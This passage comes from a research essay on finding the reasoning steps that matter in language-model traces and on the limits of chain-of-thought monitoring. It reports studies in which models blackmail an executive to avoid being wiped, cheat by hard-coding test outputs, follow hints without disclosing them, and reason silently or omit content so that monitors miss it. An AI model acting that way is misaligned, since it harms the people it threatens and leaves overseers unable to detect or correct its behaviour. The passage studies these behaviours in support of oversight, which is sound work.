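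It is less clear why calculation ranks highly in the thinking traces but not under counterfactual importance. One reason could be that the similarity filter treats a correct calculation and a mistaken one as the same sentence. Counterfactual importance would then leave out the rollouts with the mistake, which advantage keeps, and miss much of the benefit of calculating correctly. Bogdan and colleagues also found that resampling a calculation produced a different sentence less often than resampling a plan, which leaves fewer rollouts for estimating counterfactual importance.

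The models and problems also differ. Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote the thinking traces, is much smaller than the 14-billion-parameter model that Bogdan and colleagues studied, so its answers may depend more on avoiding arithmetic slips. But in its correct traces, calculation ranked first only on GSM8K, while uncertainty ranked first on both AIME datasets. Correct GSM8K traces contain few consequential steps, so the high average for calculation may rest on a few cases. The thinking traces contain only 617 consequential steps in total, an average of about 11 for each combination of the three datasets, two outcomes and nine categories.

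The choice of unit could contribute too, because a paragraph that a labeller calls a calculation may also contain the plan that started it.

The studies' findings on final answers also seem to conflict. Final answers had the lowest counterfactual importance of any category in one study, but were the most often consequential category in incorrect traces in the other. Du and colleagues, who reported theicorrect-trace result, suggest that a model with thinking off often invents a wrong answer at the end. The low score in the first study is weak evidence against this, because final answers were only 0.7% of its sentences, or about 20, and it combined correct and incorrect traces.

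The boundaries between categories are also unclear. In the transcript about 66666, GPT-4o labelled "Let me check that" as uncertainty, "Let's try that approach to cross-verify" as planning, and "Wait, let me check my calculations again" as self-checking. All three sentences start a check. Planning and uncertainty sentences scored high on counterfactual importance while self-checking sentences scored low, so a different labeller could change the ranking.

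The most consistent result is that expressions of uncertainty rank highly in both studies under measures that let the model continue. Some tools for drawing the structure of a trace only partly represent these steps. To sketch a trace, Jiang and colleagues use a prompt that requests its "logically essential" steps and excludes backtracking and most checks, although their finished tree does record them. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) has a language model draw a graph in which each new attempt branches from an earlier starting point, never from a dead end. Such a graph describes the argument that the model kept, so it can omit what made the model change course. For example, the wrong count in S1 might have no link to S2, even if doubt about that count led the model to check.

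### Predicting importance from the text

Language models that read the whole trace can use more information than function labels provide. Du and colleagues tested four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, as judges of traces written by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off. Each judge was given the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and estimated how much that step changed the chance of reaching the response's final answer.

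The researchers also trained each of the four models on about 1,200 traces to predict the chance of reaching the final answer after each step. They estimated a step's importance from the difference between the predictions before and after it. They tested these trained models, called critics, on other traces from the same five datasets and on a sixth dataset, AMC 23.

The main score was PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the same as the share of steps that are consequential, which is about 0.02 here. Because the labels come from 50 rollouts per step, they contain random errors, so even a perfect judge would score below 1. The researchers estimated the highest achievable score, the noise ceiling, by using half of the rollouts to predict labels calculated from the other half.

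The critics' results on the five training datasets were:

| Result | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Noise ceiling for PR-AUC | 0.51 to 0.64 | About 0.6 |
| Precision among the top 0.5% of steps | 8% to 16% | 55% to 60% |
| Noise ceiling for that precision | 72% | About 61% |

On incorrect traces, the critics reached about half the PR-AUC ceiling, and the few choices they were most confident in were almost as accurate as the noise allowed. On correct traces, they reached only 10% to 20% of the ceiling. The untrained judges were much weaker. The best scored 0.065 over all traces, and judges that estimated the chance of success before and after each step did no better than random.

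Consequential steps may be easier to find in incorrect traces for uninteresting reasons. They are often statements of the final answer, which are easy to recognise, and obvious mistakes may stand out more than good ideas. The critics also saw the correct answer, so they could tell which traces had ended wrongly. Someone monitoring a model on new problems would not have the correct answer.

The gap also depends on how the researchers define importance. When they measured each step's effect on reaching the correct answer, instead of the answer the trace gave, the critics' overall scores fell to between 0.028 and 0.092, against a ceiling of 0.60. Relative to chance, though, the critics did at least as well on correct traces as on incorrect ones. So the results don't show that important steps are always harder to identify in correct traces, but the critics missed most of the measurable signal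 under either definition.

Traces from Qwen3-8B gave similar results. With thinking on, consequential steps are rarer, and critics scored 0.037 to 0.066 against a ceiling of about 0.3. All these traces are small models' solutions to mathematics problems. Stronger critics might do better, but the largest critic was no better than the smallest at predicting a step's effect on the trace's own answer in the training datasets, so size alone may not help much.

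The two self-checks in the geometry trace have the same function, but only the second affected the answer, so a function label isn't enough to find the steps that matter. Du and colleagues say that the two look equally important from the text alone, but their content differs. The first check is for a possible "error in the problem setup", which it doesn't specify, whereas the second is for a possible error in "the coordinate assignment for point A". The text therefore contained a clue to which check mattered, but only for a reader who could work through the geometry and find the sign error in that coordinate.

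Agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) estimated from activations when nine models had settled on an answer. Most mismatches between these estimates and the text occurred in steps the model wrote after it had apparently settled. Three language models judging from the text alone mostly agreed with one another, but they labelled 82% of the inspected cases as premature convergence, a different category. The two categories overlap, since in both the model settles on an answer before its text shows it, so the judges may have noticed the early answer and chosen the other label.

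An intervention gives stronger evidence that these steps were unnecessary. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that fell only into the "after settling" category, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Replacing neighbouring or random steps did more harm. Many steps that looked like ordinary reasoning therefore had little or no effect on whether the answer was right. The estimate of when a model had settled used the probability of the correct answer, so it couldn't detect when a model had settled on a wrong answer.

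### What the text leaves out

The strongest reason to doubt that any parser could find the important steps is that a trace doesn't show what the model might have written instead. In the invented rollouts, the model started the decimal check in S2 40% of the time, and S2 had an advantage of 0.30. If another model starts the check 95% of the time, and the success rates with and without it stay the same, the advantage falls to 0.025. Both models could write the same trace, and a parser would then give S2 the same score for each, although its advantage is 12 times larger for the first model.

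Counterfactual importance avoids part of this problem because it compares S2 only with different sentences, but it still depends on how often those sentences lead to 19. If the second model usually accounted for the leading zero without a decimal check, S2 would hardly matter, and the written trace would not show this.

A predictor can partly make up for the missing information by learning how a particular model tends to behave. The critics did this to some extent, since they learned from rollouts by the model whose traces they judged. A general RST parser learns nothing about the model, so it could be useful only if important steps have similar discourse roles in most models' traces. The consistent results for uncertainty give this some support.

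A discourse graph can't add information to the text it describes, but it can make some of that information easier to use. The critics already had the full text, so their low scores on correct traces suggest that discourse structure will have limited value there. But the critics had few training examples, and a stronger model might identify relations they missed, so their scores don't set a firm upper limit. For example, a graph of the geometry trace could link the effective self-check to the correction it led to and then to the answer, while the vague self-check might have no such path.

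Even an inaccurate method can save rollouts. On correct traces, about 2% of steps are consequential, so a researcher who tested steps at random would need about 50 tests to find one. A researcher who tested only the critics' top 0.5% of steps would need between 6 and 13. Resampling would then show which of the critics' choices were wrong.

But resampling can't recover steps the method never selected. The method's top choices include only about 2% to 4% of all consequential steps in correct traces, and roughly 10% to 15% in incorrect ones. Discourse structure is therefore more promising for finding a few examples to study than for ruling out other important steps in a trace.

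### A fair test

Existing work provides most of the parts for a direct test. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) uses an RST-inspired prompt to divide a model's answer into nuclei and satellites, but it applies the prompt to answers about hypothetical situations, not to reasoning traces with resampled steps. The prompt also tells the parser to include only causal steps stated in the text, so the graph describes the explanation and not what produced it.

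*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* uses a small Llama model to rate, from 0 to 10, the strength of the dependency between every pair of steps. These ratings could also be compared with resampling. But the method merges fragments shorter than 100 characters, and every step of the constructed trace is shorter than that, so it would merge S2 into a larger unit before the model rated any dependencies.

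Bogdan and colleagues nearly had the data to test whether discourse structure finds the steps that matter. They asked GPT-4o in their labelling prompt for the earlier sentences each sentence depends on, and they had rollouts for the same sentences, but they don't report whether sentences with more dependents, or with a path to the answer, had larger effects.

A fair test could work as follows:

1. Start with traces that already have rollouts. Du and colleagues have released theirs, so the main expense would be annotation. Lee and colleagues spent about $2,600 on 1,260 traces, or roughly $2 each.
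2. Score the same steps with every method. The released rollouts start at paragraph breaks, while RST usually divides text into clauses. The researchers should decide in advance how to combine clause scores, for example by giving each paragraph the highest score of any clause in it.
3. Hide the rollouts and the correct answer from the annotators, so that they can't adjust the structure to fit the result.
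4. Test promotion scores, relation labels and paths to the answer separately. RST might fail as a ranking even if some of its relations identify important steps.
5. Compare these with simple baselines: a step's position, its length, its function, and the rating of a language model that reads the plain text. Then check whether adding discourse structure to all of them improves the prediction.
6. Measure both advantage and counterfactual importance, because they treat routine steps differently.
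7. Use different problems for training and testing. Ten traces of one problem share so much content that a predictor could memorise which idea solves it.
8. Report PR-AUC and the precision of the top choices next to a noise ceiling, with correct and incorrect traces kept separate.

Position is an especially important baseline. Steps after the answer has settled have almost no effect on it, so a rule that ranks early steps first could score well. RST tends to favor late steps, because the conclusion of a trace is often its most central unit. Also reporting results without the steps after the answer settles would show whether a method can do more than separate early steps from late ones.

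The researchers also need a similar control for each step's function. They could shuffle the structural scores among steps of the same trace that have the same function. If the shuffled scores predicted importance as well as the original scores, the tree or graph would add nothing to the function labels.

The 20 traces in *Thought Anchors* would be too few. At 1.3 consequential steps per trace, the rate with thinking off, 400 traces would contain about 520, or 260 for each outcome if they divided evenly. If the baselines found 20% of the 260 steps for one outcome and discourse structure found 30%, the counts would be 52 and 78, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors if the steps were independent. Steps from the same problem are not fully independent, so a study might need more traces. At the price above, annotating 400 traces would cost about $830.

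### The test applied to S2

In the constructed trace, S2 raises the chance of reaching 19 from 60% to 90%. Suppose the last 10 points come at S5, when the model writes "So 19 bits". If a consequential step must change the chance by more than 10 points, S2 is consequential and no later step is. A good method should rank S2 near the top of the seven steps.

| Method | Rank of S2 |
|---|---|
| RST promotion score | 5th |
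| RST promotion score, with S2 as the main point of its span | 2nd |
| Credit passed back through the graph | Tied for 3rd with S1, S3 and S4 |
| Earlier steps first | 2nd |
| Longer steps first | 4th |
| Planning steps first | 1st |

The original RST tree does worse than every baseline here. With the other choice of nucleus, it only matches the baseline that ranks early steps first, which needs no parsing. The function label does best, although S2 could rank lower if a labeller called it a self-check instead of a plan. One invented trace is no evidence about which method works in general, particularly since S2 imitates a sentence already known to be important.

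The real transcript is a slightly harder test. Bogdan and colleagues print its first 74 sentences with their function labels. Eight are plans and 13 express uncertainty, so a researcher who resampled only those two categories would test 21 sentences, including sentence 13, where the model switches to decimal. Because each test needs rollouts from just before and just after the sentence, the number of starting points would fall from 75 to 34.

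Links between steps might narrow the search further. Some of the eight plans, such as "Let me compute each term", only continue work already under way, while sentence 13 proposes a new way to get the answer. In ReasoningFlow, an annotator could mark that difference with a "verify" or "backtrack" arrow. Keeping only sentences with one of these arrows would probably leave fewer than ten to resample. We don't know whether the same rule would find the important steps in other traces.

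## What a monitor can conclude from the steps it reads

The overseer of a deployed model usually has to judge from its reasoning text, because resampling even ten sentences may take too long when the model is about to act. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to deceive a user or get around a restriction. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a typical arrangement, in which a frontier model reviews both the actions of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) and the reasoning text the agent uses to plan them.

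Reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods, though they say it will miss some misbehaviour. Because it may also be fragile, they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

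Monitoring relies on the text carrying information about what the model will do or why. How much information a monitor needs depends on the conclusion it has to support. To raise an alarm, it only needs words that appear more often before misbehaviour than before ordinary behaviour. To explain an act, it needs the steps that produced it. To rule out hidden influences on the model, it needs traces in which any such influence would leave a visible sign.

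### "The stated motive caused the act"

The blackmail scenario tests whether a motive in the text explains what the model did. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a consulting firm's emails. The emails show that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. that day. In some traces, the model writes something like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" and then threatens to expose the affair. A monitor could easily conclude that the model blackmailed Kyle to survive.

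Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. In all four models, statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience of any category, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. When their content stayed out of the rest of the trace, the distribution of outcomes changed by only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes and about equally likely, that would be a change of two to four percentage points. Plans, such as a sentence proposing an email that makes clear the affair will come out, had larger effects.

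The figures for self-preservation are surprisingly small. Even if a sentence had no effect, chance differences between two batches of 100 rollouts with two common outcomes would average about 0.01 nats. The figures may be small because nearly all the rollouts around these sentences ended the same way. If so, the sentences were unnecessary where they occurred, but a similar sentence might still matter where the outcome was uncertain.

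The experiment gives good reason to doubt that writing about survival caused the blackmail. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model had survival as a goal, because the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt during every rollout. The model can respond to the threat of being wiped without writing about it. A plan to make Kyle cancel the wipe also serves survival, whatever reason the model writes for it.

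The statements about survival may even be responses to the prompt, which instructs the model to consider what its situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

Macar and colleagues consider their result suggestive, because a model working through a complicated situation often has to write down its goals to use them. But they tested only the text, and the model's internal representations might differ from it, so they don't consider the result definitive. A more direct test of the motive would be to change the emails so that nobody plans to wipe Alex, then compare the rates of blackmail.

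A step with no causal effect can still be evidence of what a model intends. Suppose that 1% of traces end in blackmail, and that remarks about survival appear in 60% of those traces and 5% of the others. A trace with such a remark has about an 11% chance of ending in blackmail. That is reason enough for a monitor to pause the agent, even if the remark is only a symptom and deleting it would change nothing, as with "Therefore, the answer is no" in the résumé experiment.

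A model's mentions of its own survival may not remain a useful warning sign. If the model blackmails just as often without them, training that discourages alarming sentences can remove the mentions without changing the behavior. Plans are harder for the model to drop, because it tends to return to them and the blackmail depends on them. A monitor that looks for plans is therefore probably more robust than one that looks for stated motives.

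### "No suspicious step, so no hidden influence"

A trace can also contain nothing suspicious even when something in the prompt has pushed the model towards its answer. Macar and colleagues studied this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They had a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 answer each question 100 times as written and 100 times with a hint favouring a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

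They then transplanted each trace into a prompt without the hint:

1. Cut the trace after a sentence.
2. Place the partial trace after the original question, leaving out the hint.
3. Let the model continue 100 times and record how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Repeat for every sentence.

The model no longer has access to the hint, so the hint can influence the answer only through the transplanted text. The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually over the trace instead of jumping at one sentence. The model also didn't immediately reject the transplanted reasoning, as it might have if the hint had produced an obvious error.

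Macar and colleagues use the term "nudged reasoning" for the way a hint can slightly bias each of the many small decisions in a trace, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A monitor looking for a false sentence may not find one, because the bias lies partly in what the trace leaves out, such as doubts the model would otherwise have raised.

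Resampling single steps would also have trouble detecting a gradual shift. Suppose the share of hinted answers climbs steadily from 20% to 80% over 30 sentences, or two points per sentence. No sentence would reach the ten-point threshold that Du and colleagues use for a consequential step. Detecting a two-point change when the share is near 50% would take about 9,800 rollouts on each side of the sentence.

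The hint does not explain all of the gradual rise, because any trace that argues for B tends to make B more likely as it goes on. A useful control would be traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If their curves looked the same, the transplant would show how any argument for an answer gradually makes that answer more likely, and the missing "Wait"s would be better evidence of what the hint did.

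The researchers also argue that the reasoning is genuine, though biased, because hints fail to change the model's answer more than 80% of the time. This evidence is inconclusive, because a hint could fail on most questions and still lead the model to rationalise a chosen answer on the rest.

The résumé experiment varied only the candidate's name, to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and found a similar pattern. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason in hiring decisions. But sentences favouring an interview appeared at somewhat different rates for Black women and White men, and the differences were in the same direction as the bias in the decisions (a correlation of 0.25).

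Across the eight résumés, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, although the result was statistically significant for only five. The average may overstate the role of biased reasoning. If some of the sentences merely stated the decision, they would account for much of the effect without explaining it.

No monitor could find this bias in a single trace, because a remark that an applicant is overqualified may be reasonable. The bias shows only when the model makes that remark more often for some names than for others. An auditor can detect it by changing the name and comparing many traces, but only if she already suspects that the name affects the model's response.

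### "The trace mentions the cue, so it is faithful"

Many faithfulness tests add a cue to the prompt, such as an expert's opinion. If the model follows the cue, researchers count its trace as faithful only if the trace mentions the cue. Du and colleagues asked what the individual steps contribute in such a test.

The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, 100 personal anecdotes from a dataset called Scruples. Readers had strongly agreed that each anecdote's author was in the wrong, and the added cue suggested the opposite. The model gave the cue's answer in 37% of cases without the cue and 95% with it. At least one step was consequential in 58% of the traces without the cue, but in only 15% of those with it. The gap is about seven standard errors, and a similar pattern held for just the anecdotes where the model hadn't given the cue's answer without seeing the cue.

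In most of the cued traces, no single step changed the answer much, not even a step that mentioned the cue. A model might write that an expert defends the author, discuss the author's intentions at length, and reach a verdict that was nearly certain before it started writing. A monitor that accepts the whole trace because it mentions the expert would overestimate how much the moral discussion affected the verdict.

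But a mention with a low advantage can still be true. If the cue makes an answer 95% likely from the start, the steps can barely raise that probability. The drop from 58% to 15% is what we should expect from a strong cue. A sentence such as "I'm following the expert" could be accurate and still have no advantage, because the cue had made the answer likely before the sentence appeared.

The mention is useful to a monitor because it discloses an influence, but it doesn't show whether the remaining steps had any effect.

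### Does the answer pass through the text?

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to measure faithfulness without designing a new cue for every task. They treat the prompt *P*, the chain of thought *C* and the answer *A* as points on a path. In faithful reasoning, the information that determines the answer travels from *P* to *C* to *A*. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut from *P* to *A*. They set three requirements:

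- Sufficiency: the trace determines the answer, so H(*A* | *C*) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
- Completeness: the prompt adds almost nothing once the trace is known, so I(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

A monitor that only reads transcripts can't check necessity, as Jia and colleagues point out, because that requires an intervention. The other two requirements also offer less protection than they seem to. The paper describes the three properties as logically independent, but sufficiency limits how incomplete a trace can be:

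I(*P*; *A* | *C*) = H(*A* | *C*) − H(*A* | *P*, *C*) ≤ H(*A* | *C*)

A trace that ends with "The answer is B" leaves almost no uncertainty about the answer, so it is both sufficient and complete by these definitions, whatever led the model to B. The traces in the hint study could also pass, since their text carries the bias without mentioning the professor. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of completeness, which requires the text to disclose the critical causes and not just carry their influence.

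Jia and colleagues compared several measures of these properties on two models, using science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B scored as more faithful on measures based on entropy and gradients, as the researchers had predicted. One measure of necessity, which blocks the answer's access to the trace and records how far the model's prediction shifts, gave the reverse order. With only two models, an uninformative measure would produce the predicted order half the time, so the result is modest support for the measures that did.

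The same framework suggests ways to train models. One is to block the answer's attention to the prompt while updating the model, so that training can't directly reinforce the shortcut from prompt to answer. The researchers tested this and three related methods on tasks that included repairing code, where a model can cheat by hard-coding the outputs that the visible tests expect while its trace describes an ordinary bug fix. The methods made such cheating more visible in the traces.

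*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes another approach, which rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitoring in three models whose traces had become less useful, for example because of training against a monitor. In other models, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. That is useful for an alarm, but the approach has the same limitation as the hint study, because a trace can be highly informative about the coming answer and still leave out the reason for it.

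### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The best argument for trusting a trace is that some tasks are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. "When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors" (Emmons et al., 2025) makes this argument, and Macar and colleagues rely on it when they call the blackmail result suggestive. Errors tend to spread more on hard questions, which fits this argument because it suggests that models rely more on their text when they need it.

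Necessary reasoning is easier to monitor because the model can't leave it out and still complete the task. The model could in principle disguise the content, but it would then have to do its reasoning in that disguised form. This argument doesn't apply to influences that require no reasoning, such as a professor's hint or an applicant's name, or to acts so simple that the model needs no plan.

At each step of a chain of thought, Li and colleagues compared whether the model had internally settled on the correct answer with whether the text had stated it. The two agreed on an average of only 61.9% of steps across nine models and seven benchmarks, and agreement tended to be lower where writing a chain of thought improved accuracy more. So the traces that help a model most may be poor evidence of when it reached its answer.

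This conflicts less with Emmons and colleagues than it first appears, because the comparison counts a mismatch in either direction, including cases where the text contains the answer and the internal signal doesn't. The comparison also concerns when the answer appears, and a trace could contain every step of a harmful plan even if its answer appears 20 steps late.

The broader disagreement over monitoring is partly about what traces are for. Barez and colleagues object to treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model's computation, and the hint study supports them. Korbak and colleagues defend it as one source of warnings among several, which requires much less of the text. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* defends traces more strongly, arguing that reading them compares well with other ways of interpreting models, which also leave things out. It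 also argues that traces are most likely to mislead when training discourages a model from revealing its reasons, which matters because developers control that training.

### Reasoning that models no longer write

Models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning, which weakens the argument from necessity because fewer tasks require written steps. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests of frontier models that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested earlier managed problems that would take about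 six.

The figures show that the boundary can move quickly. Relying on written reasoning to monitor a model on a 20-minute problem would have been much safer with the earlier models. But the figures describe mathematics problems, so they don't show how elaborate a deception a model could plan without writing it down.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. If the link holds, ordinary progress will improve silent reasoning even if no developer aims for it.

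Earlier work by OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning shows, and worse with more post-training. The newer OpenAI study finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can improve that control. AISI's tests likewise found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Those tests don't show how often a model would leave content out without being told to.

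OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. Its more direct tests of Astra support this conclusion. According to the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote Korbak et al. (2025), which asked developers to report such changes.

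There may be fewer load-bearing steps to find when a model can work out its answer without writing out the steps. The model can still write a fluent trace that includes plans and checks, and only an intervention would show that it didn't need them.

### Investigating a suspicious trace

After an alarm or an incident, an investigator may have time to run causal tests. The following order puts the least expensive tests first:

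1. Decide what to establish. To justify stopping the agent, it's enough that the suspicious text predicts harm. The remaining tests are for finding the cause.
2. Make the model answer or act without reasoning, perhaps 100 times. If it nearly always does the same thing, it didn't need the trace, and resampling individual steps will probably show little.
3. Draw up a shortlist from the text. Include plans, expressions of uncertainty, steps that start a check or change the approach, and any step that states the suspected motive. A discourse graph can add candidates, but its accuracy is too uncertain to justify removing any.
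4. Resample from just before and just after each step on the list. If a removed idea keeps coming back, remove it repeatedly before judging its effect.
5. Change the suspected influence in the prompt. Delete the hint, swap the applicant's name or cancel the wipe, then compare the outcomes over many runs.

For a trace of 144 sentences with 20 shortlisted steps, the fourth stage needs at most 40 starting points. With 100 rollouts from each, that makes at most 4,000 rollouts. If the trace comes from an agent, every rollout has to run in a simulated copy of its environment, because the agent might otherwise send real emails or delete real files.

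A positive result from this procedure is more informative than a negative one. If resampling a plan reduces blackmail from 80% to 10%, the plan mattered at that point in the trace. If none of the 20 tested steps has an effect, an important step may still be among the 124 untested ones. If there is exactly one, testing 30 of those at random would find it only 24% of the time.

Neither structure nor resampling is enough when many steps each contribute a little, as in the hint study. Changing the prompt can then reveal the influence, but only if the investigator thinks of the right change. When the model has reasoned silently, the decisive computation isn't in the text. An investigator with access to the weights can look for it in the activations, but a probe may find information the model never used. Without that access, the overseer has to rely on the agent's actions and on limits to what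 it can do.
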